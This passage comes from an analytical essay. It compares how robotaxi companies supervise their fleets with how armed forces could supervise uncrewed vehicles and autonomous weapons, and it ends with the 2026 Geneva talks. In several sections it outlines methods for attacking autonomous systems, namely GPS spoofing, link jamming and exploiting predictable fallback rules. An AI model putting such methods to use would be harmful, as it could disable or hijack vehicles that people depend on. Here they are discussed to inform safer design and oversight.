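The unit can set the trigger in advance. If six requests are waiting, no new convoy leaves. On a normal day the queue is that long for only about four minutes in 24 hours, so false alarms cause little disruption. After the fault, it reaches that length in about two minutes. If six or more requests are still waiting two minutes later, the person in charge halts five convoys. By then about 15 vehicles will have stopped wherever they were, but the rest can still reach stopping places the unit chose beforehand. When the link recovers, the convoys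 should restart one at a time, because 60 vehicles setting off together might cause another surge.

Halting is easy to justify on a guarded road inside the base, but on a road under threat the commander might prefer to turn the convoys back. That decision also belongs in the plan.

### Requests that never come

If the fault cuts the link completely, the supervisors see no requests, which looks like a quiet shift. They normally receive an average of ten requests every five minutes, so the chance of receiving none in that time is about 1 in 22,000. Five minutes without a request should therefore count as a fault. A status message from every vehicle every few seconds would reveal a lost link much sooner. The vehicles also need their own rule for how long they may continue without a link.

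Having vehicles request human help works on the road if they can wait for a response and their software detects when they need help. Interiano explains that Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if nobody answers. Detecting the need for help is harder to guarantee. Cummings describes a Cruise car that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. The car's software had predicted the bus's position from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected lidar (laser) data that showed where it was.

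A unit can look for such mistakes by using separate software to flag conflicts between sensors, which might have caught the bus error. It can also review random stretches of driving in which the vehicle sent no requests. If each of the four supervisors spent ten minutes an hour on this during normal operations, they would see about 1% of the fleet's driving, enough to find a common fault but probably not a rare one.

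A military system can request human guidance before an attack, as long as it doesn't attack without an answer. A missile defense system usually can't wait for a reply, but it could flag uncertain cases earlier. During a quiet period, for example, it could list the friendly aircraft that its software had trouble classifying, so that the crew could find out why.

### Logging every exchange

Logging works on the road if someone reviews the logs and they show what the operator saw, as May Mobility's screen recordings do.

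Military transport and surveillance fleets can do the same, but each vehicle should encrypt its log and store as little as possible, because an enemy could learn routes and operating patterns from a captured vehicle. The control station should keep the full record. For air defense, the log should include the firing mode and whether the screen displayed it, because confusion over the mode contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown.

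Attack drones are a harder case. If a drone loses its link and finishes the attack by itself, the explosion destroys its onboard recordings. The station's log ends when human control does, so investigators have no record of what the drone did on its own, which is what they would most want to examine.

### Releasing software in stages

A company that installs new software on a few vehicles first can catch a fault before it reaches the rest of the fleet, provided those vehicles encounter the situations that would expose it. Waymo tests every release, but its August 2025 release still caused the school bus problem. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) warns against accepting a convincing demonstration in place of testing, and wants companies and regulators to agree on certification criteria before the public can use safety-critical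 AI systems. Military buyers are also tempted to treat a convincing demonstration at an exercise as a substitute for testing.

A supply fleet can copy staged release almost unchanged. An air defense unit can run new software alongside the old on live radar data, without letting the new software fire. This is a good test for false alarms because there are many friendly flights to track. If new software had tracked all 41,000 coalition sorties over Iraq in 2003 and called none of them a missile, its false alarm rate would probably have been below about 1 in 14,000, assuming those sorties were representative of later ones. The same test would have shown much less about how often the software would miss a real missile, because there were only nine.

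Attack software can run on recorded video in the same way, though the enemy may not look or behave as it did in the recordings. Staging updates also carries a risk in war, because drones still waiting for an update keep a weakness that the enemy may already know about.

### One person who can stop the fleet

Waymo suspended service in San Francisco almost three hours after dispatchers began calling its hotline. A fleet would probably stop sooner if a named person had the authority to halt every vehicle on incomplete evidence, without risking their career. This practice works on the road because an unnecessary stop mainly loses money and inconveniences people, at least if the cars park out of the way.

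Scharre (2016) warns in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that a malfunctioning autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and that other weapons of the same type could have the same flaw and fail at the same time. Stopping an attack fleet is therefore more important than stopping a taxi fleet, and usually means only a missed opportunity. Because a stop order works only if it reaches the weapons, those that may lose their link need limits on time and area that end the attack without one.

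Stopping a defensive weapon exposes the people it protects, as the Air Force's 2003 restrictions on Patriot did. The person in charge needs narrower options, such as switching off automatic fire in one sector or against one type of target. If commanders had ruled out automatic classification of anti-radiation missiles, for example, the battery could still have engaged ballistic missiles, and the Tornado might not have been shot down.

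### Checking that the fault has gone

A company can show that a repair to its autonomous cars worked if the cars meet the same situation many times afterward and someone outside the company counts how often the fault recurs. A military supply fleet that drives the same routes every day can do this fairly quickly. An air defense unit can count false alarms among friendly flights but has to test against missiles mostly in exercises. Repairs to attack systems are the hardest to verify, because the systems are used rarely and the enemy adapts. Ten attacks without a recurrence show only that the failure rate is probably below about 26%.

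The armed forces have trouble fixing known problems even in crewed aircraft. In December 2025 the GAO reported that such problems with the V-22 Osprey had gone unresolved for years (Marine Corps Times, 2025). A Navy review published at the same time found that the office in charge had let identified risks accumulate (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

Department rules require each service to track recommendations to completion when an accident involves more than one service. This is useful, but a recommendation can be marked complete without fixing the problem. Waymo's cars, for example, kept passing school buses after the repair meant to stop this was complete.

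### Public inquiries and privileged ones

The NTSB investigates in public. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-206(I)* (2004), an instruction on joint inquiries, explains that witnesses may have a lawyer and cannot be forced to incriminate themselves, but their statements are not privileged and the relevant parts become public. The assistant who answered "No" in Austin therefore had good reason to be careful with investigators. But the preliminary report published the exact wording of the prompt, so other companies could check their own software for questions that ask two things at once.

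American military safety investigations run separately from legal investigations and aim to prevent a recurrence quickly. Under Department of Defense rules, the safety privilege covers statements made under a promise of confidentiality, as well as the investigators' own analysis, including causes and recommendations. Investigators must make the promise explicitly, and only when they need it to get a witness to cooperate. They can offer it after aviation accidents, friendly fire and accidents involving complex systems, a category that presumably includes most uncrewed fleets.

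Kirtland Air Force Base says the privilege encourages complete candor. This is plausible, especially for an operator who pressed the wrong button and could otherwise blame the software. The effect is hard to measure because people who keep quiet leave no record of what they knew.

The drawback is that outsiders have little access to the findings, which stay out of freedom-of-information releases and lawsuits. The leaders of the two armed services committees in Congress can read them at a briefing, but may not publish them or pass them to colleagues. Contractors must sign a nondisclosure agreement, and only those directly supporting the investigation may see confidential witness statements. These restrictions could matter a good deal if a supplier wrote the software that an operator misread. The services may release findings after 30 years if this would not harm national defense or the privilege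 itself.

According to The Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege*, the court in *Machin v. Zuckert* held that the privilege protected the investigators' deliberations but not the factual findings of Air Force mechanics, and the Supreme Court recognized the privilege in 1984. Outsiders may therefore learn what happened but not what the investigators think caused it.

Some of the missed learning had causes other than secrecy. The rules let the services pass reports to each other for safety purposes, but Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that those flying the Osprey had no formal method of sharing timely safety information. They held a conference in May 2025 but had no firm plan for another. Weakening the privilege would not have fixed the lack of a formal method, and might have made witnesses less frank.

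NHTSA's order also covers only crashes, not near misses, and the Pentagon lets each service decide how to handle near misses. If an air-defense battery almost fires at a friendly aircraft, the incident may never appear in a department-wide record. The military rules also exempt damage from direct enemy action, so a truck that drives into a ditch while an enemy is jamming it might count as a combat loss, even if better software would have prevented the crash.

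The civilian side is also less open than the NTSB makes it look. Some companies withheld incident details from Senator Markey's office (2026), which found a "patchwork of safety practices". Companies might get franker accounts from their staff if, like the military, they promised confidentiality to people who report errors that nobody else had noticed.

### What the armed forces could share

A useful incident record could leave out almost everything an enemy wants, including the date, place, unit name, radio frequencies, sensor ranges and classification thresholds. It would state the operator's task, which requests the machine sent or failed to send, roughly what the screen showed, how many seconds the operator had, whether they could still stop the machine, what the unit changed, and whether the fault came back.

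The Tornado entry might record that software classified a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile, that the aircraft's identification equipment did not reply, and that the crew had about a minute to decide and no view of the wider airspace. The British Ministry of Defence published more detail than this a year after the shootdown. Any force that supervises an automatic weapon could learn from such an entry, which would not reveal how fast or steep a flight path has to be for Patriot to classify it as a missile.

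Existing rules seem to allow much of this. They encourage the services to share totals and sanitized reports instead of privileged reports, and permit reciprocal agreements with other federal agencies about similar systems. An agreement with NHTSA on driverless trucks would be a natural start, because the Army's trucks and Aurora's face many of the same problems. Civil aviation offers a precedent for reporting near misses. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and controllers, removed the identifying details and published the results.

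Under the rules, only a service's safety center may sanitize a report, and some accidents count as too well known to disguise. In a small fleet, even a count of failures could show an enemy how many vehicles work. Publishing totals a year late and in broad ranges would reduce that risk. For weapons, it may be wiser to share the records only with allies and other services.

### The practices compared

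None of the verdicts in this table comes from a trial in a military fleet.

| Practice | What makes it work on the road | Unarmed transport and surveillance | Defensive weapons | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certify by task, suspend after an error | Separate tasks, spare staff, traceable errors | Yes | Certify, but mostly on simulated errors; spare crew may be lacking | Yes, alongside any legal inquiry |
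| Staff for the peak | Predictable demand and a fleet that can shrink | Yes, with planned halts | No, the enemy sets the demand | Partly, since the commander chooses when to launch |
| Let the machine ask for help | It can wait and knows when it is confused | Yes, where stopping is safe | Before an attack, rarely during one | Yes, if no answer means no attack |
| Log every exchange | A secure record of what the operator saw | Yes | Yes, including the firing mode | Only until the link fails |
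| Release software in stages | The first vehicles meet typical situations | Yes | Run in parallel to find false alarms | Partly, on recorded video and test ranges |
| Name one person who can stop the fleet | An unnecessary stop does little harm | Yes, with chosen stopping places | Only by sector, mode or target type | Yes, while the link lasts |
| Check that a repair worked | Many later encounters and an outside count | Yes | For false alarms more than for missiles | Seldom enough uses to tell |
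| Share incident findings | Public crash reports and inquiries | Yes, sanitized, including with civilian agencies | Sanitized, with allies and other services | Sanitized, with allies and other services |

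## Where the comparison with road fleets fails

People who doubt that armed forces can learn from robotaxis usually argue that a missile cannot pull over, that taxis have no enemy, and that killing requires a kind of judgment that driving does not. Each argument is partly right but has exceptions that affect how a force should design and supervise its machines.

### Nowhere safe to stop

A car that loses contact with its remote staff can nearly always stop, and stopping is usually its best option. An uncrewed aircraft, boat or weapon has several fallbacks, but none is safe everywhere.

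| Fallback | Where it works | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The vehicle knows its position and has enough fuel | An enemy can predict the route and wait along it |
| Loiter until the link comes back | Plenty of fuel, no air defenses nearby | The vehicle becomes an easy target and may run out of fuel |
| Land, ditch or drift | Friendly or empty ground or water | Capture, or injury to people below |
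| Self-destruct | Over empty ground | Debris, and the loss of a working vehicle to a false trigger |
| Continue | Unarmed work, or a target that a person has just checked | An attack that nobody can call off |

Capture is a danger even in peacetime. In August 2022 an Iranian ship towed an unarmed American sailing drone in the Persian Gulf, and released it only after a US Navy patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. Self-destruction prevents capture, but if losing the link is enough to trigger it, an enemy can destroy a whole fleet by jamming. The trigger needs a second condition, such as somebody tampering with the vehicle.

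An operator can sometimes stop an attack safely after the weapon is in flight. Scharre recounts an American attack on a mobile radar in Serbia on April 17, 1999. The weapons officer in an F-15E was using the picture from a bomb's nose camera to steer it toward coordinates from headquarters. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, he steered the bomb into an empty field several hundred meters away. The recording later showed a church and nothing identifiable as a radar.

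The officer had about nine seconds to understand the picture, and he needed both a working link and an empty field. If the link had failed in that time, the bomb would probably have hit the church or something close to it. A commander can plan for this by choosing an approach over empty ground, much as a taxi company can choose where its cars park in an outage.

Like military systems, cars sometimes have nowhere safe to stop, such as on railroad tracks or an elevated highway. But a company can keep its cars away from most such places, while an armed force often has to operate in them.

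Stopping a defensive weapon is physically simple but leaves people unprotected. Scharre adds that the crews of today's automatic defenses usually work beside the weapons, are connected to them by cable, and can disable them by hand. If a force supervised such a weapon from another continent, the order to stop would have to pass through software, and a single hack could start the weapon firing and block that order. A remote operator therefore needs a way to cut the weapon's power that does not depend on the software controlling it.

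### A link that somebody wants to break

Robotaxis lose their connections because of power failures, overloaded networks and faults in central servers, whereas in war an enemy breaks connections on purpose. Jamming drowns out a signal with noise, spoofing replaces it with a false one, and flooding overwhelms the operators or the software with decoys and false alarms.

Jamming works best near the target because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If an operator is 10 kilometers from a target and a jammer of equal power stands beside the target, a drone halfway there receives both signals at the same strength. One kilometer from the target, the jammer's signal is 81 times as strong as the operator's, and at 500 meters it is 361 times as strong. Directional antennas and frequency hopping help the operator, while hills may help either side. But the operator still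 tends to lose control near the target, where a last look matters most.

Spoofing can be harder to notice because the vehicle appears to be working normally. In 2012 a team from the University of Texas at Austin sent false satellite navigation signals to a small helicopter drone. The signals indicated that the drone was rising, so it descended until a safety pilot took over. Iran claimed to have used a similar trick in 2011 to capture an American RQ-170 stealth drone, though American officials blamed a malfunction. Military navigation signals are encrypted and harder to fake than the civilian ones the Texas team imitated.

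An enemy can also exploit a system that is behaving correctly, which Scharre calls behavioral hacking. For example, if a drone always turns home after 30 seconds without a link, an enemy can send it home by jamming the link for 31 seconds.

Road fleets also face deliberate interference. In 2023 activists in San Francisco stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, a form of behavioral hacking. In 2025 a prankster said that he had got 50 people to order Waymo cars to the same dead-end street, which is a form of flooding. But the company can call the police or block an account, and the people responsible had little to gain from finding a new method once the company fixed the problem. An enemy army has much more to gain and will spend accordingly, so a fleet's record against cones and pranks is weak evidence of how it would cope with a military jammer.

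Jamming gives designers a strong reason to add autonomy. If most drones lose their link in the last kilometer, the force can accept the losses or let software finish the attack, as Ukraine's terminal guidance does. A target may then move out of view, so designers may be tempted to let the drone search for it, and later to let it choose a similar target nearby. Each small change makes the software do more in the part of the flight where nobody can correct it.

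The obvious reply is that a weapon without a link should not attack. Scharre sets out three rules that a force could choose for an uncrewed vehicle when communications fail:

- **Fail-safe:** it attacks only targets that a person has already authorized, and defends itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming.
- **Fail-dangerous:** it attacks only authorized targets, but may use limited lethal force to defend itself.
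- **Fail-deadly:** it may also attack new targets that nobody has approved.

Even the first rule lets an attack continue after the link fails, so a force that wants to prevent any attack without a link needs a stricter rule.

Such a rule would be less of a handicap than it seems if some communication survives. Scharre suggests that a person in a nearby vehicle could approve targets over a short-range link that resists jamming. The drone could send a photograph instead of video. A 50-kilobyte photograph takes 40 seconds to send over a very slow link of 10 kilobits per second, which is acceptable for a parked radar vehicle but too long for a moving truck. Scharre also doubted that attacking forces needed fully autonomous weapons even where communications were contested, but he was writing in 2016, before the war in Ukraine showed how much jamming a drone pilot might face. That war has strengthened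 the case for letting a drone finish an attack on a vehicle a person has selected much more than the case for letting it choose its own targets.

The serious objection to "no link, no attack" is that an enemy could defend itself completely with a cheap jammer. Scharre accepts that a country fighting for its existence may reasonably take bigger risks than one that isn't.

A sensible compromise is to limit how long a weapon may act on what a person last saw. A small drone needs about 18 seconds to fly its final 500 meters, and someone on foot can walk 25 meters in that time. If the operator has just seen no civilians around a marked vehicle, they can at least estimate the risk of letting the drone finish its attack within seconds. But if the drone has been searching alone for half an hour, someone could have walked 2.5 kilometers, and the area may have completely changed since the operator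 last saw it.

### Identical machines, and the enemy's machines

Common-cause failures stop hundreds of robotaxis at once, so armed forces can learn from road fleets how these failures arise. Road fleets are a weaker guide to the consequences, because a faulty weapon may keep firing rather than stall and block a street as a robotaxi does.

Scharre argues that one person's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make precisely the same mistake at the same time, while copies of the same software may. When eight F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, all of their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Testing had missed the problem even though everyone knew about the date line.

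Suppose a force sends out 200 armed drones, each with a 0.1% chance of attacking the wrong targets on a mission. As with stalled taxis, if they fail independently, ten would almost never fail at once. If a shared flaw makes them all fail together, the chance of any failure is only 0.1%, but all 200 would then fail, and with four missiles each they could fire 800. The expected number of faulty drones is 0.2 in both cases, so an average failure rate doesn't distinguish between them. Scharre therefore wants commanders to add up the damage that all weapons of one type could do before anyone could stop them.

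The harm that an undiscovered flaw can cause depends heavily on the weapon's design. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area and dives into any enemy radar it detects, can destroy one wrong target at most. A reusable drone with the same sensor could destroy several and range more widely. Limits on ammunition, area and flight time therefore reduce the harm from flaws that nobody has found yet, which testing cannot do.

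The behavior of two opposing systems is harder to predict because neither side will show the other its software. Scharre's example is the stock market crash of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost almost 10% in minutes. Investigators and researchers still dispute the cause, but trading programs reacting to each other at least made the fall worse. Exchanges have since added circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price drops too fast, but in war nobody has the authority to halt both sides.

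Robotaxis from rival companies, like drones from rival militaries, operate without knowing each other's software, and two of them might well block each other in a narrow street. Neither company gains by tricking the other, and a city can order both to fix the problem. No similar authority oversees two armed patrol drones in a crisis. One might treat the other's evasive turn as an attack, and the shooting could begin before either government knew of it. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* adds a slower danger, that swarms too small or stealthy to detect could make a country fear for its nuclear forces.

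A human decision can break such a chain. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov's example supports having someone who can pause the process, but it is weaker evidence that this person will usually judge correctly. People remember the case because it ended well, and the crew of the Vincennes also used context but reached the wrong conclusion.

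### A peacetime record

Miles are a natural measure of a road fleet's experience, and Waymo's fleet drives millions of them every week on streets that change slowly. Combat engagements are few, differ from each other, and are often secret.

Even the right denominator for an error rate is unclear. Scharre notes that two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 war were against friendly aircraft. That is 18%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Patriot batteries may also have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and two mistakes in that many observations would be an excellent record.

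Running many peacetime tests doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a weapon classifies 10,000 objects in exercises without a mistake. The 3/*n* rule puts its error rate below 0.03%, but only for conditions like those in the exercises. If a fifth of the objects it meets in war involve decoys or jamming, and it misclassifies 10% of those, its overall error rate is at least 2%, about 67 times the limit estimated from the exercises.

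People tend to be overconfident in their estimates when data are scarce. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around one in 100 flights, while managers said one in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. A military buyer should ask who produced a failure estimate and what evidence they used, especially if the estimated risk is very low.

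The US Navy's submarine force is the best evidence that an organization can become much safer without a fleet of thousands to learn from. According to Navy testimony that Scharre quotes, the United States lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a program that checks design, materials, construction and testing throughout a submarine's life. By 2003 it had lost only one more, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. But SUBSAFE protects against seawater, which does not adapt as an enemy does, and Scharre doubts that many services in many countries could keep up such discipline for every autonomous weapon.

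### A clear lane and a lawful target

The remote assistant in Austin who wrongly told a car that it could pass a school bus was answering a factual question. The bus's signals were either active or not, and a reviewer could check the recording. Some questions on the road require judgment, such as whether to cross a solid line to get around a wreck, but they rarely require anyone to decide whose safety to sacrifice.

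International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, requires an attacker to make several judgments. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarizes them. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the likely civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps to spare civilians, which can include calling off an attack when the facts change.

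Distinction depends on behavior as well as appearance. A soldier who is surrendering, or too badly wounded to fight, is no longer a lawful target, although the uniform looks the same. A civilian who picks up a rifle may temporarily become a lawful target, or may just be guarding livestock.

Proportionality is even harder to automate because a recording can't show the right answer. Two experienced lawyers could agree on every fact about a fuel truck parked beside a market and still disagree about whether to strike it. Showing staff old scenes with known answers would be a good way to test robotaxi assistants. It also works for testing whether military staff can identify a tank, but only partly for testing whether they can judge if an attack is acceptable. Software can estimate how many people are near the truck, and may do so better than a tired officer, but somebody still has to decide how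 many people it is acceptable to endanger and how much destroying the truck is worth that day.

A weapon's design determines how specific the decision to launch it can be. Scharre compares the Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. A HARM flies for about four and a half minutes and is effective only against a known or likely radar, so the person who launches it can consider whether that radar stands next to an apartment block. A Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so its operator can judge only whether it is generally acceptable to attack radars in the area. Both weapons might detect a radar equally well, but the Harpy's operator may not learn where the radar was until after it is destroyed.

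### Twenty seconds for each target

Putting a person back into the process does not help much if that person has no time to judge. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), citing the Guardian, notes that Israel's army has used AI to help draw up target lists in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about one such system, Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man, although they knew that about 10% of the names were wrong. The army disputed this account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

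If the officers' account is right, a reviewer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve 180 names an hour, 18 of them wrong. To halve the errors, the reviewer would have to catch nine mistakes an hour from a few lines of data. In the highway experiment described earlier, people needed 7 to 12 seconds just to take in where the cars were. Twenty seconds seems too short to assess a person's role in a war and the likely harm to their neighbors.

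Human approval can be meaningful even when it must be given quickly. Scharre describes C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases. The software tracks friendly aircraft and blocks fire around them, and an operator then confirms that the object is a rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. A trained operator with a good display can do this in seconds because the checks are narrow and factual, and other people have already decided when the system may fire.

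A reviewer who approves many machine-proposed targets in seconds therefore controls only what they can check in that time. That may be everything that matters for a rocket, but it is very little for a person on a list, unless someone else has already done the slower work and the reviewer can see it. A force could test its reviewers during training by adding known mistakes to the list and counting how many of the mistakes they reject. If they approve nearly all of them, their review adds delay and a formal sign-off but prevents few errors.

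### When people should exercise judgment

The United States argues that people can exercise judgment when they design a weapon, authorize it and decide where to use it, and need not approve every shot. This argument has considerable merit. Someone who spends a day studying shipping before sending an autonomous torpedo into an empty stretch of sea may judge better than someone with poor information and ten seconds to decide. The Tornado shootdown also showed how much early design choices matter. Scharre himself thought in 2016 that some autonomous attacks on military vehicles could already be lawful within tight limits of time and space, such as undersea attacks with no civilians present.

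However, a judgment made early goes out of date, and this happens faster in a town than at sea. The American position is therefore much less convincing where people move in and out of the area during the attack.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps people harmed by conflict, starts from that problem. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people directly or have effects their users cannot predict, and restricts the rest. Cordula Droege, a senior ICRC official quoted by Qubit, says that not every autonomous weapon needs a ban, but that machines targeting human beings cross a moral line. The ICRC's president, Spoljaric, argued more broadly to the UN Security Council on November 24 that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of fighting beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

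"Unpredictable" will be hard to define. Scharre points out that a complex system may behave predictably nearly all the time, yet nobody can be sure of the conditions in which it will fail. The rule against targeting people is easier to apply, and its military disadvantage seems small. Scharre says soldiers on foot move slowly enough for a defender to approve each shot, and attackers face the worst jamming mostly when they target radars, aircraft and missile launchers. But a vehicle may have a crew, so a treaty's drafters would have to decide whether attacking a tank counts as targeting the people inside.

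Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, goes further and wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) report that meaningful human control became a major theme of the UN talks in May 2014. They break it into three parts: the operator makes an informed and conscious decision, the operator knows enough about the target, weapon and surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful, and the weapon is tested and its crew trained.

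The phrase is no vaguer than the "appropriate levels" of judgment in the American directive, though critics call it vague, and the three parts make it usable. The crew that shot down the Tornado approved the shot themselves but lacked the information to judge it, so they fail the test. A pilot who launches a HARM at a radar in open desert probably passes, although nobody can recall the missile. The phrase is therefore most useful when it describes what the person knows and can change, rather than only whether a human pressed the button.

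Some researchers, including the roboticist Ronald Arkin, have argued for years that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and exhaustion, and sometimes deliberately. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until someone shoots at it. Scharre agrees that precision-guided weapons have greatly reduced civilian casualties. If autonomous weapons did the same, banning them would lead to more civilian deaths.

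Waymo's record gives some support to the argument that autonomous weapons could cause less harm than soldiers, because its software has caused less harm than human drivers. But showing this took many millions of miles of driving and an open comparison with human drivers, and no armed force has published anything similar for weapons that choose their own targets. Precision-guided bombs are weak evidence because they became better at hitting targets that people had chosen, while the dispute is about letting software choose them. A robot will also hold its fire only if its commander is willing to lose it. The more modest argument that software should be able to block a human's shot, as C-RAM does near friendly aircraft, has better support and doesn't require autonomous attack.

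### The Geneva talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva early on November 21, 2026. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. A group of government experts will develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack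 of binding treaty* (2026). The group had agreed on elements of a possible text before the conference.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting treaty negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries support binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel are among the opponents. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports that Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. Yet Ukraine depends heavily on drones that finish their attacks without a link to an operator. It could accept a protocol and keep using these drones if the protocol restricts how a weapon chooses its target but does not restrict terminal guidance.

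In October, a larger number of states, 163, voted in a UN General Assembly committee to call for negotiations on an instrument, which is different from voting for a ban.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that it fell short of the binding agreement the secretary-general had wanted by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. Both descriptions are fair, since the parties now have a task and a date, but the countries that objected this year can object again in 2028. Activists mostly blamed Russia for the delays, and diplomats told reporters that its procedural objections had caused some formal sessions to be cancelled, according to the Greek site InfoCom.

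Some observers want willing states to negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties that banned antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could be stricter and finished sooner. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both earlier treaties, and since 2025 several of Russia's neighbors have left the mine treaty because they fear an invasion. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might bind mainly the countries least likely to build them, though it could still influence what suppliers sell and what allies will do together.

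The outcome does not change the duties of someone who runs an uncrewed fleet today. The existing law of war already applies to every attack, whatever the machine does by itself, and other duties depend on national rules such as the American directive.
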